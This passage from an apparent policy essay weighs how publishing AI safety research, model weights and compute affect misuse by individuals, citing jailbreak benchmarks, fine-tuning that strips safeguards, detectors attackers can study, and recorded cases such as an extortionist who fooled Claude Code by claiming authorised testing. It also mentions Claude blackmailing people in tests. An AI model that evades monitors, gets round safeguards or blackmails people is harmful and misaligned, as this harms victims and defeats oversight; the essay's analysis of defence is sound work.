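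In a broader study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card, the page that describes a model to its users. About three-quarters had some safety information, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The safety sections often say only that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining how it was tested or when its safeguards fail. Documentation depended more on each developer's habits than on a model's popularity. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so user demand doesn't seem to push developers to say more.

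Model cards show that an idea can catch on. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019, and Hugging Face later built them into its site. Almost every popular model now has one, presumably because a card takes little effort and the site provides a place for it. The demanding parts, such as describing a repeatable safety test, remain optional and are often missing, a pattern that roughly fits the adoption formula.

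None of this reveals much about careless individuals. François and colleagues cite a count of 1.57 million generative models on Hugging Face in November 2024. The 500 most popular models, which Chae and colleagues examined, would be about 0.03% of those, and an unaffiliated developer's model is far more likely to be among the rest. The fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi tested are closer to the relevant group, but their safety scores don't establish whether a developer knew about a published method, rejected it or used it badly. The evidence that small teams adopt safety research is therefore weak. Better evidence would come from asking them or observing what they do when a platform makes a safeguard easier to install.

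### What laboratories keep to themselves

Some safety research never reaches outside developers. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models, including on safety. Both companies still publish important safety papers, but outsiders can't tell how much of their safety work goes unpublished.

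Laboratories may often leave safety research unpublished because writing a paper takes time and many results are too minor to justify it. They also have reason to withhold work that would help attackers, or methods of supervising advanced models that would make those models more capable.

Other suggested motives for withholding safety research are speculative. A company might keep a good safety method to itself so that it can sell its models as the safest, or hide a worrying result because regulators might act on it. Publishing can bring bad press, as it did for Anthropic after it reported that its Claude model had blackmailed people in tests, but it is unclear whether such coverage has led other companies to publish less. Sandhaus and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that companies developing self-driving cars hold back crash data partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive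 advantage.

Companies could share more with one another without publishing it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to exchange some information, though they haven't made the full agreement public. Sharing may save them from repeating one another's work, but the careless developer in the example would still face a cost of $200,000, unless a member company builds the method into a model that the developer later uses. Such developers may not lose much, because a laboratory's work on monitoring its own customers would be little use to someone who fine-tunes a small model at home.

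### Safety research needs weights and compute

Researchers outside the large companies need a model's weights to do some safety work. They can send prompts to a hosted model, but they usually can't examine its internal activity or change its parameters, and Han and Takahashi's patch required both.

The research group EleutherAI made this case early. It began in July 2020 as an online community of volunteers who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3, whose weights the company had kept private. Stella Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that the founders felt withholding such models had stifled research on their abilities, limitations and biases. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* adds that some abilities appear only in large models, so experiments on small ones can miss them. Because GPT-3 had existed for some time without causing a catastrophe, the group thought researchers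 should study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived.

The post's other main argument is that restriction is futile. According to the post, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from OpenAI publishing the paper, which showed that building such a model was fairly simple. Well-funded organisations were already copying it. The post also offers a guess that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody could keep the technology from them.

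This argument is reasonable for governments and companies, which could pay for their own training, but much weaker for individuals, most of whom couldn't. Individuals learned from a published paper that GPT-3 was possible, but only published weights would let them run something like it. A person's budget may also be a poor guide to how dangerous they are if a single poisoner can cause a disaster. EleutherAI itself ruled out releasing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

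Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. The same access also lets people disable safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to do this.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the objection by noting that a safety test applies to only one version of a model. Someone can remove the safety training with a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. The altered version might fail the test that the original passed, but nothing requires anyone to test it before people use it, and others can alter it again.

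Some arrangements would give researchers part of what they need. A developer could offer fine-tuning on its own servers for a time before releasing the weights, or release most of a model while keeping some layers private. Casper and colleagues caution that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and that nobody yet knows how well the approach would protect large ones. A developer could also give the weights only to vetted researchers, but this would exclude the unknown newcomers whom EleutherAI wanted to help. An older model would be enough for many research questions, and releasing one adds little danger if equally capable models are already public.

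Safety researchers need compute too. O'Brien and colleagues had to train 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether filtering worked. By the usual formula, training one model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, or two-thirds of the reference budget, and a fair comparison needs at least one model trained with filtering and one without. A cloud provider looking only at the bill would struggle to tell this work from a malicious developer's project. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow such experiments and the training of new models on the scale of GPT-3, but not new open-weight models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.2, which took about four times as much compute as the cap allows.

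## What published safety research does for attackers and defenders

Malicious developers will not install safeguards, so publishing safety research can reduce the damage they do only by helping other people defend against them, and attackers can read the same research. The defenders include the companies that host models, the banks and social networks through which attackers reach their victims, and the programmers who maintain vulnerable software.

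Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give a framework for weighing how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They consider mainly deliberate misuse and leave out the general benefits of open science, so a publication that does badly by their standard may still be worthwhile.

### Who gains from a publication

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would otherwise discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could make it about the others. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

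Published research helps attackers only if they find it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. The research may supply almost everything they need or almost nothing. Research meant for defence can also help attackers. For example, someone who knows how a detector works may be able to avoid it.

Attackers gain most from published research when they have enough skill to apply it but not enough to discover it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea helps experts who could not quite have reached it alone. Code helps less skilled people who, unlike experts, could not rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help people who could not afford the training. For individual misuse, finished tools are probably a bigger concern than papers, although a paper can lead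 someone else to build the tool.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether defenders already had the knowledge and whether they can use it. They then consider how many more people would start working on a defence, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it would be to get people to adopt it.

The framework contains no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how its parts fit together. Suppose *a* attackers already have some knowledge and publication gives it to *g* more. Suppose also that publication leads to a defence that stops a share *s* of attacks. If each attacker tries once, there are *a* successful attacks without publication and (a + g)(1 − s) with it. Publication reduces the total only if

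s > g / (a + g).

Suppose 30 attackers already know about a weakness and 10 more learn of it from a paper. Publishing the paper reduces successful attacks only if the resulting defence stops more than a quarter of attacks. If only 5 already know and 35 learn of it, the threshold rises to seven-eighths. The share stopped depends on how well the defence works and how many people adopt it. A perfect software patch that reaches 90% of computers stops 90% of attacks, while a detector that catches 92% of fakes but runs on only a fifth of websites stops about 18%. These figures are invented, and real attackers are not all equally dangerous.

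### Why software flaws are a special case

Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, and the patch usually removes the flaw completely. Many programs update themselves, and a repair to a website protects every visitor at once. Flaws are plentiful and easier to find than new scientific results, so attackers may well find them without help. In the formula, *s* is high and *g* is small compared with *a*. These are good reasons to disclose a flaw publicly once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

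Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with other fields where defence is harder:

| What the research reveals | Is there a good defence? | How would people adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, a patch | Often through automatic updates |
| A weakness in master-key locks, published in 2003 | Only giving up master keys | Owners replace the locks building by building |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost none against a nuclear bomb | Knowing how to make the fuel doesn't help anyone build a shelter |
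| How to imitate a person's voice | Partial | People stop trusting voices, or companies screen calls |

AI misuse is often hard to defend against because AI systems can imitate people in ordinary social situations. In 2019, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is too useful for most people to give up. Software that detected artificial voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes mistake real voices for artificial ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

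This conclusion applies less well to AI-assisted cyberattacks, since those often exploit flaws that programmers can patch, though defenders may not have much time to do so. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Models such as GLM-5.3, which turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, could shorten that delay further.

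### GPT-2: a release in stages

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the version with 124 million parameters immediately, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned in those nine months.

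OpenAI published safety research alongside the weights, including samples of the model's output, an assessment of who might misuse it, and software for detecting its text. Four outside institutions also studied the model, some under a legal agreement that gave them early access.

Some outsiders could already build a model similar to GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full version. A student in Munich replicated it, then decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published their version, partly to show that withholding the original was pointless. By November 2019, OpenAI accepted that secrecy would not stop a motivated attacker.

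But few attackers seemed able to use the model. OpenAI watched websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding and no sign of carrying out their ideas. The discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

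Defences were promising but incomplete. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. The company published the detector's code to help other researchers, but acknowledged that attackers could use it to avoid detection. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, an earlier, simpler detector was only 76% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary readers were not a reliable defence either. In a Cornell study, they found hand-picked fake articles from the two largest versions of GPT-2 about as credible as real *New York Times* articles.

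The delay gave OpenAI time to do this work, but there is little evidence that it prevented misuse. The monitoring results are also what one would expect if GPT-2 was too weak or awkward to be worth misusing.

### Grover: a detector that can write fake news

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a model called Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Given a headline and details such as a date and a website, Grover writes the article. When it rewrote propaganda written by people, the articles' average trustworthiness rating among readers rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

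Zellers and colleagues then trained a version of Grover to tell Grover's articles from human ones. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. The researchers concluded that releasing strong text generators would help defenders. The detector was built from the generator, so in this case the safety research was hard to separate from the model weights.

In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers argued that the model was too weak to do much damage and that researchers needed the weights to study attacks and defences. He added that a serious attacker could easily build something better, since the largest version cost only $35,000 to train. That is about a third of the $100,000 reference budget, so even an individual with the right skills might have managed it. The team published the smaller versions, shared the largest with more than 30 research groups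 after checking who they were, and released it publicly some months later.

Grover's accuracy is less impressive when fake articles are rarer than in its test, which used equal numbers of real and fake ones. Suppose one article in 100 on a website is fake and the detector misclassifies 8% of both real and fake articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 92 of the 100 fakes but also flag 792 real ones, so only about one in ten flagged articles would be fake. A detector that rarely flags human writing could still be useful, even if it misses many fakes. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute found that Grover caught only a small percentage of text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, but almost never flagged text written by people. Even a few positive results could justify suspicion of an account that posts a lot.

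Attackers can adapt too. When Grover's developers kept only the articles that got past the detector, those articles were harder to detect unless the detector could learn from many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to give everyone the detector.

Later work also cast doubt on whether defenders need the generator. Solaiman and colleagues got better results from a detector based on RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, than from one based on a similarly sized version of GPT-2. Training such a detector requires samples of a generator's output, which a developer can publish without releasing the weights. Researchers need the weights to learn what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning a model, but they could get access to the weights under an agreement, as the Middlebury team did.

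### Different kinds of safety research

Published results of tests for dangerous capabilities can persuade a company to strengthen a model's safeguards or keep the model closed. They can also show an attacker which model to choose, and detailed test questions about a dangerous subject may contain information the attacker can use. The results help defenders most before a developer releases the model's weights, when it can still decide not to. After release, defenders can only use the results to prepare in other ways.

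Interpretability research is probably less useful to most attackers because applying it takes considerable skill. But someone who learns which parts of a model produce safe behaviour might be able to weaken those parts as well as strengthen them. If a skilled person turned that knowledge into a simple tool, many others could use it.

Oversight methods let people, or other AI systems, supervise what a model does. A company that hosts a model can use them to notice a customer planning an attack or an agent exceeding its instructions. Publishing the general method helps other companies do the same, but publishing the exact monitor is riskier because an attacker could practise against a copy, as with Grover's detector. The company's monitoring would not cover a malicious developer running a private model, who might use published oversight methods to make the model follow harmful orders more reliably.

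Studies of weak safeguards are the easiest safety research for an attacker to use, because the attacker may only have to copy a jailbreak prompt. Whether publication also helps defenders depends on where the model runs.

A company can repair a hosted model for every customer at once. Lent and colleagues caution that this is often harder than patching ordinary software, because the weakness may be part of how the model works and retraining may cost too much. The company can still restrict access while it looks for a better solution.

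Nobody can fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so publishing safety research might help only developers of future models and companies that host the current one.

Publishing a jailbreak for a downloaded model may do little extra harm, because a malicious developer can already remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The danger is more serious if the method also works on stronger hosted models. In that case, researchers can do more good by warning the hosting companies before publishing.

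### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security experts have long argued against "security by obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy obtained it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, think AI developers can learn from this tradition. They accept that secrecy may give a well-designed system some extra protection, but they object to making it the main defence because that gives the owners false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

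In one of their examples, organisations published supposedly anonymous records, including people's Netflix histories, and researchers then showed that they could identify individuals in them. Experts had already raised doubts, but organisations took the danger more seriously after these demonstrations. AI companies might similarly ignore a weak safeguard until someone shows publicly that it fails.

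That is a strong argument for publishing the fact that a safeguard failed, but a weaker one for publishing everything needed to repeat the attack. Openness also improves security only if people look for flaws in a system and its developers promptly fix them. Developers can't fix flaws in copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Hall and colleagues note a suggestion that AI may be closer to biosecurity, where weaknesses are also hard to fix and researchers share less.

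They acknowledge other limits to the comparison. It can be unclear whom to warn about a flaw, since a leak of training data, for example, affects the people in the data as well as the developer. Publishing the measure developers use to judge a system can also make the measure less useful, because people start trying to score well on it instead of improving the system.

Hall and colleagues see a limited parallel between the misuse of published safety research and the misuse of encrypted messaging. Security experts defend encryption even though criminals use it, because it also protects dissidents and journalists. The parallel seems weak for detailed descriptions of attacks on safeguards against biological weapons, because encryption protects its users directly, while a published attack protects people only if it leads someone to build a better defence.

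### The case for restraint

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) argue that researchers should weigh possible misuse before releasing their work. Delaying a release may give defenders time to prepare. Even if current systems are not dangerous enough to need such precautions, researchers could develop sensible rules before more dangerous systems arrive.

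Restricting publication could also concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy companies and countries, and companies could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to hide ordinary commercial research. Whittlestone and Ovadya think independent institutions and clear procedures could reduce both problems. They also suggest assessing risks before a project starts, as ethics boards do in medicine. That would be difficult for AI, because much of the research produces general methods with many possible uses.

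The case for restraint is more controversial in interpretability research. Researchers who understand models better may learn how to make them more capable, which could bring dangerous abilities within reach of people with less money. On this view, researchers should share the most consequential findings freely, but only within a network of people who have promised not to use them to advance AI capabilities.

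There are good reasons to publish most interpretability research now. Researchers don't yet seem close to findings that would make powerful models much cheaper to build, and publishing helps the field attract people and build on earlier work. Keeping interpretability research private would also achieve little while other researchers openly publish direct improvements in capabilities. Withholding a particular result could still make sense if it would clearly make powerful models much cheaper to build.

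### Ways to publish less than everything

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the developer about a flaw privately, give it time to respond, and then publish. Lent and colleagues recommend 60 to 90 days' notice. This works well for hosted models. Researchers can also warn the developer of an open-weight model or the site that distributes it, but delaying publication doesn't make existing copies safer. Warning developers also takes time, especially when a study covers dozens of models from different developers.

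Researchers can also give sensitive material only to people they have vetted. Zellers did this with Grover, but found it slow and disliked having his team set the rules alone. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then report embarrassing results without fearing that the developer would cut off their access.

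Controlled access can fail suddenly. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. A leaked research report or set of attack prompts would be just as hard to withdraw.

MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, combined several of these precautions in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by an average of about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three models are too few to say much about small models in general.

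MLCommons divided its material as follows:

| Published | Available only to approved reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and its loss of safety under attack | Each model's results for each type of harm or attack |
| Results by type of harm, averaged across models | Individual prompts and responses |
| Broad categories of attack | The specific attacks and the code that produces them |
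| Scoring rules and error rates | The models and instructions used for automatic scoring |

Maple and colleagues treated every publication as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm it could cause. For weapons capable of mass killing, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all the models. They withheld some other results because they could not yet give reliable margins of error. They also wanted to stop developers from training models to pass the test without making them safer in general.

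This last reason may matter more than preventing misuse for these models. A malicious developer can already remove the models' safeguards and hardly needs MLCommons' prompts. Keeping the prompts private does more to protect hosted models, if the same attacks work on them. It also means that small developers can't use the attacks to test their own models, and that outside researchers need MLCommons' approval to check the results.

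Many researchers have given these choices little attention. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model security published between 2019 and 2024. Only 37% mentioned possible misuse, and about half did not discuss ethics. Some researchers claimed that nobody could misuse their defence, while others recognised that attackers could study a defence to get round it.

None of the 80 papers reported coordinated disclosure. Some researchers may have warned developers without mentioning it. Many of the papers studied models that the researchers had trained themselves or older ones such as Google's BERT, so a warning might have achieved little. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the papers came without usable code. They worry that this hinders defenders more than attackers, who have stronger reasons to spend time rebuilding the code.

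Lent and colleagues point to a better example from outside their sample. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a hosted language model, reported it to OpenAI, and published their paper after the company had reduced the risk.

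## Recorded cases of misuse by individuals

In the clearest recent cases of individuals or small groups misusing AI, the attackers mostly used hosted models trained by large companies. State campaigns are a different problem because governments have money and staff that individuals lack. Incidents in which an AI company's own agents cause harm are also different, because no outsider is misusing them.

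### Break-ins

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and blackmail them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent looked for vulnerable networks, helped break into them, sorted the stolen files and drafted ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, though Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid.

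The criminal had told the agent that this was authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts, started building a classifier to detect such activity and sent technical details to partners. The same report covers the sale of ransomware written with AI. Anthropic says people with few technical skills can now develop such programs, which used to take years of training.

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a relatively unskilled intruder, probably one person or a small group looking for money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the intruder used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The firewalls had login pages exposed to the internet, weak passwords and no second login step. In several organisations, the intruder then copied the whole database of staff logins.

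The intruder recorded repeated failures against better-protected targets in their notes. AI had produced attack plans and a large collection of tools, but the intruder couldn't adapt when a plan went wrong and usually moved on to an easier victim. In this case, AI seems to have increased the scale of the attacks more than the intruder's skill.

A third attacker got further with difficult targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. Working alone, the hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Claude helped to develop and debug one of the attacks, which exploited a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the software behind many websites.

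The hacktivist stole records of party donors and members, as well as student applications, some of them from minors. The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine that combined these records with data from older leaks, letting visitors to a hidden website look up people connected with a political movement by name. Anthropic doesn't describe how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand, so it's hard to tell how much Claude contributed.

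The whole campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a customer's account. The real customers paid for the computing, and the hacktivist's requests blended in with theirs. In another case, a Russian-speaking attacker stole keys from an AI company and then tried to do the same to about thirty others in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. Success would have let the attacker use the model, but not necessarily obtain a copy of its weights.

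### Violence discussed with a chatbot

In February 2026, a teenager shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about building and using firearms over the previous eight months. She had also discussed explosives and imagined mass shootings.

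In June 2025, OpenAI closed an account on which she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees wanted to warn the authorities, but the company decided not to. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI says it found only after the shooting.

Nobody can say whether she would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT. School shootings happened long before chatbots existed, and people can get advice about guns elsewhere. But monitoring had produced a warning eight months before the attack, and closing her account neither stopped her from using the service nor alerted anyone who could have intervened.

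In a more recent case, Australian police arrested a 29-year-old man in October 2026 after Interpol flagged his conversations with Claude, according to The Straits Times' *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans*. Police allege that he said he would attack a childcare centre near his home. His lawyer called the remarks a stress-induced outburst with "no weight behind" them. If the lawyer is right, the case shows that reporting more users will lead police to arrest some people who never intended to hurt anyone.

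*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It separates attack planning from propaganda, for which extremists already use AI widely. It also cites a test of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism, in which a third gave answers that the testers judged useful to terrorists. Carrying out an attack still takes much more than a useful answer, and the count of plots doesn't show how many would have happened without AI.

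### A team that trained its own classifier

None of these people trained a model. A small Russian freelance team working on software for attack drones in 2026 did train an image classifier, according to Anthropic, using combat footage from Ukraine to tell enemy targets from friendly ones. The team used Claude for the programming. The software could select targets, including people, and order an attack without human approval. The team was testing parts of the software on real hardware when Anthropic found and banned the accounts.

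The team is a borderline example of private misuse. Anthropic concluded that it was not a state body, but its members claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state organisations. Anthropic could not verify this claim.

A compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP or more would be very unlikely to cover such a narrow classifier. The team relied on a hosted general-purpose model for the harder work of writing the software.

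### Which policies could have made a difference

| Case | Who | Route | Harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Hosted model | At least 17 organisations affected; six-figure ransom demands | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Firewall break-ins, early 2026 | One person or a small group | At least two hosted services | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries | Unclear; Amazon warned its partners |
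| Political hacking, spring 2026 | One hacktivist | Hosted model, through stolen keys | At least 14 organisations entered; personal data exposed | Anthropic disrupted the campaign |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | One teenager | Hosted model, two accounts | Eight people killed | The attacker killed herself |
| Sydney threat, October 2026 | One man, who disputes intent | Hosted model | An alleged threat | Police arrested him after a tip from Interpol |
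| Attack drones, 2026 | A small freelance team | Hosted model, plus a small self-trained classifier | Software for drones that select their own targets | Anthropic banned the accounts |

The attackers in the first five cases needed no compute for training, and the drone team presumably needed little. The companies don't say how many tokens the attackers used, but even a very heavy user would need little compute compared with training. Generating a billion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each one would take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a three-hundredth of the reference budget, on chips owned by the AI company.

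The table below gives a rough judgement of whether each policy could have helped.

| Case | Limits on training compute | Limits on releasing weights | Account monitoring | Published safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | Only a strict cap on companies | No | Yes, if faster | Perhaps, by helping other AI companies recognise the pattern |
| Firewall break-ins | Only a strict cap on companies | Unclear | Possibly | Yes, but ordinary security advice rather than AI research |
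| Political hacking | Only a strict cap on companies | No | Yes, but stolen keys made it harder | A little, by teaching customers to protect their keys |
| Tumbler Ridge | Doubtful | No | Yes, if OpenAI had told the police | Perhaps, through shared standards for warning police |
| Sydney threat | Doubtful | No | Yes; it may have led to the arrest | Little |
| Attack drones | Not for the classifier | Unclear | Yes | Little |

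Today's compute thresholds would not have stopped any of these people, because the thresholds allow training to go ahead. A cap of 10^24 FLOP, imposed early enough, would probably have prevented companies from training the models used in the break-ins. It would also have prevented them from training most of the useful commercial models of the past few years. The cap would have made less difference in the Tumbler Ridge case, because a much weaker model can discuss guns.

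Limits on releasing weights would not have directly affected people who used Claude or ChatGPT, which are closed models. The firewall case is less certain because AWS doesn't name the services involved, and some commercial services run open-weight models. Release limits could matter more if banned users switch to downloaded models.

Account monitoring is the most common policy in these cases, but it rarely worked in time. The extortionist reached many victims before Anthropic closed the accounts. AWS discovered the firewall campaign because the intruder had left plans and victims' data on an unprotected server, not because an AI company reported a suspicious customer. Stolen keys are a particular problem because closing the account punishes its owner, and an attacker with many keys can switch to another.

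Bans can also be easy to get round. Anthropic describes a service that gave biologists in blocked countries access to Claude and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm, but a malicious user could use the same kind of service.

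Companies seem to have had more success preventing misuse of their strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards than the older models that attackers used. The safeguards may not be the only reason, since the newer models have also had less time to attract misuse and the older ones may have been good enough for attackers.

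Following published security advice would have helped the firewalls' owners most. Experts had recommended stronger passwords and a second login step for years, but the owners, like careless developers, hadn't followed this free advice. The intruder usually gave up when an organisation was well protected, and these protections didn't require research into AI models. Safety research could help AI companies more directly, for example by showing them how to tell an extortionist from a legitimate security tester.

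### A laboratory trial with novices

None of the cases in the table involved a biological weapon, so they don't show how much AI could help an amateur make one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this question in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only.

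Over eight weeks, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

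The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) did so, compared with five with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

The group with models did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days earlier. They also got further through the tasks, and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

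Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a substantial advantage, but a very large advantage is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result.

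The trial was also too small to show that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but both groups did much worse. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The effect was weak partly because participants couldn't always get good answers or recognise bad ones. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials in the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. More compute would hardly have helped these novices. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost about 50 cents at the reference budget's prices if the model used 100 billion parameters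 per token.

A real attacker would face problems that the trial left out, such as buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into a single process. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help or have more experience. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before they started.

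The trial's biggest limitation now is the age of the models. Participants began with those available in June 2025, and GPT-5 was released only two weeks before the trial ended. There seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a skilled person do dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones. That judgement is about skilled people, and the trial suggests that novices may get much less out of the same model.

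### What the record leaves out

Companies found most of the cases in the table by looking at what their customers were doing or what attackers had left online. Anthropic used its own safeguards and investigators to find the 832 accounts it banned for misuse related to cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no account to ban and sends no requests for a company to examine.

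Nobody knows the real detection rates, but a hypothetical example shows how much uneven detection could distort the record. Suppose 100 attackers use hosted models and 100 use downloaded ones. If companies catch half of the first group, and investigators identify the model in only two cases from the second, 50 of the 52 known cases will involve hosted models. A reader would conclude that 96% of attackers use hosted models, when the true share is half.

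Victims' reports don't correct this. Puri notes that reports of attacks rarely name the model, and an email or fake image usually gives no reliable clue. When someone does identify the software, it sometimes uses a small model. DeepNude, an app for making fake nude pictures, ran on a variant of a lightweight image model called pix2pix, and its developer didn't need a hosted service or a frontier training run. Copies of the app still contribute to sexual blackmail.

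An AI company's list of banned accounts also wouldn't reveal a model that an attacker trained privately, so the lack of a self-trained general model among these cases is weak evidence that nobody has built one. A stronger reason to think such models are rare is that an attacker could get a better one for less money.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, so the typical attacker is probably less capable than the published cases suggest. A company also has more reason to publicise attacks it stopped than those it missed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account 11 days after the shooting.

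Careful attackers may be missing from all these sources. The firewall intruder left detailed plans on a public server, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker discussed violence openly with a chatbot. An attacker who disguised each request as ordinary work would be harder to find. Court records could eventually fill some of the gaps, because police who seize a computer can find a downloaded model on it, but those records would not cover people the police never catch.

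## Combining delay with preparation

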